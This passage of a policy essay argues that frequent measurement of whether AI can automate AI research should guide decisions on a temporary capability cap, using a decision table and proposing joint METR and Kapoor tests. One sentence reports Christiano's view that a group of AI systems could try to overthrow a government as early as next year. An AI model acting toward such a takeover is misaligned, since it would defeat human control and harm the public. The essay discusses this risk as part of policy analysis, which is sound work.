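A good question to try the rule on is whether AI will soon automate AI research. The two camps expect different answers and new evidence arrives every few months, though how useful an answer is depends on who is asking.

| Decision | Would the answer change it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay for better hospital security | No, since today's attacks justify it | Act now |
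| Whether a government should hire people who can evaluate AI models | Only how urgently | Act now |
| Whether to cap AI capability for a fixed period | Yes, for many people | Keep measuring, and prepare to enforce a cap |
| Whether to take a job now or a two-year degree first | Possibly | Decide by the application deadline on the evidence available then |

Looking for cruxes is most worthwhile when deciding whether to impose a temporary cap. If AI is about to do most AI research by itself, a government may have only months to act. If open-ended research still depends on people, a cap would give up benefits for less protection. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted that success at automating AI research would count against their view, so the evidence could change at least some optimists' minds.

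Timing is a reason to prefer frequent measurement to a long study. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Christiano expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, and thinks a group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. If they are even roughly right, an answer in 2030 would come too late for this decision, but CRUX results every few months could still affect it.

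Measuring automation would take few resources compared with what would be lost by wrongly imposing or wrongly rejecting a cap, but few people can do it. METR's chief executive says the organisation has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. Their time would be better spent measuring automation than having another long argument about the odds of extinction by 2100, which would probably change few decisions in 2027.

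METR and Kapoor's group could design the next round of tests together. They would need to agree on what counts as open-ended research, how much help people may give the agents, and who reviews the papers. Before seeing the results, the optimists could say how many accepted papers would lead them to support a temporary cap, and the pessimists could say how many more rounds of rejection would persuade them that a cap was less urgent.

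People may disagree about whether AI has reached a threshold even when it is written down. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. METR's evaluators had earlier been less confident than Anthropic that its models were still below a warning threshold. The two groups would therefore need an independent judge, a date for the decision, and access to the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted. If Anthropic refused to show the analysis even to the judge in confidence, a government would have to require disclosure or decide without it.
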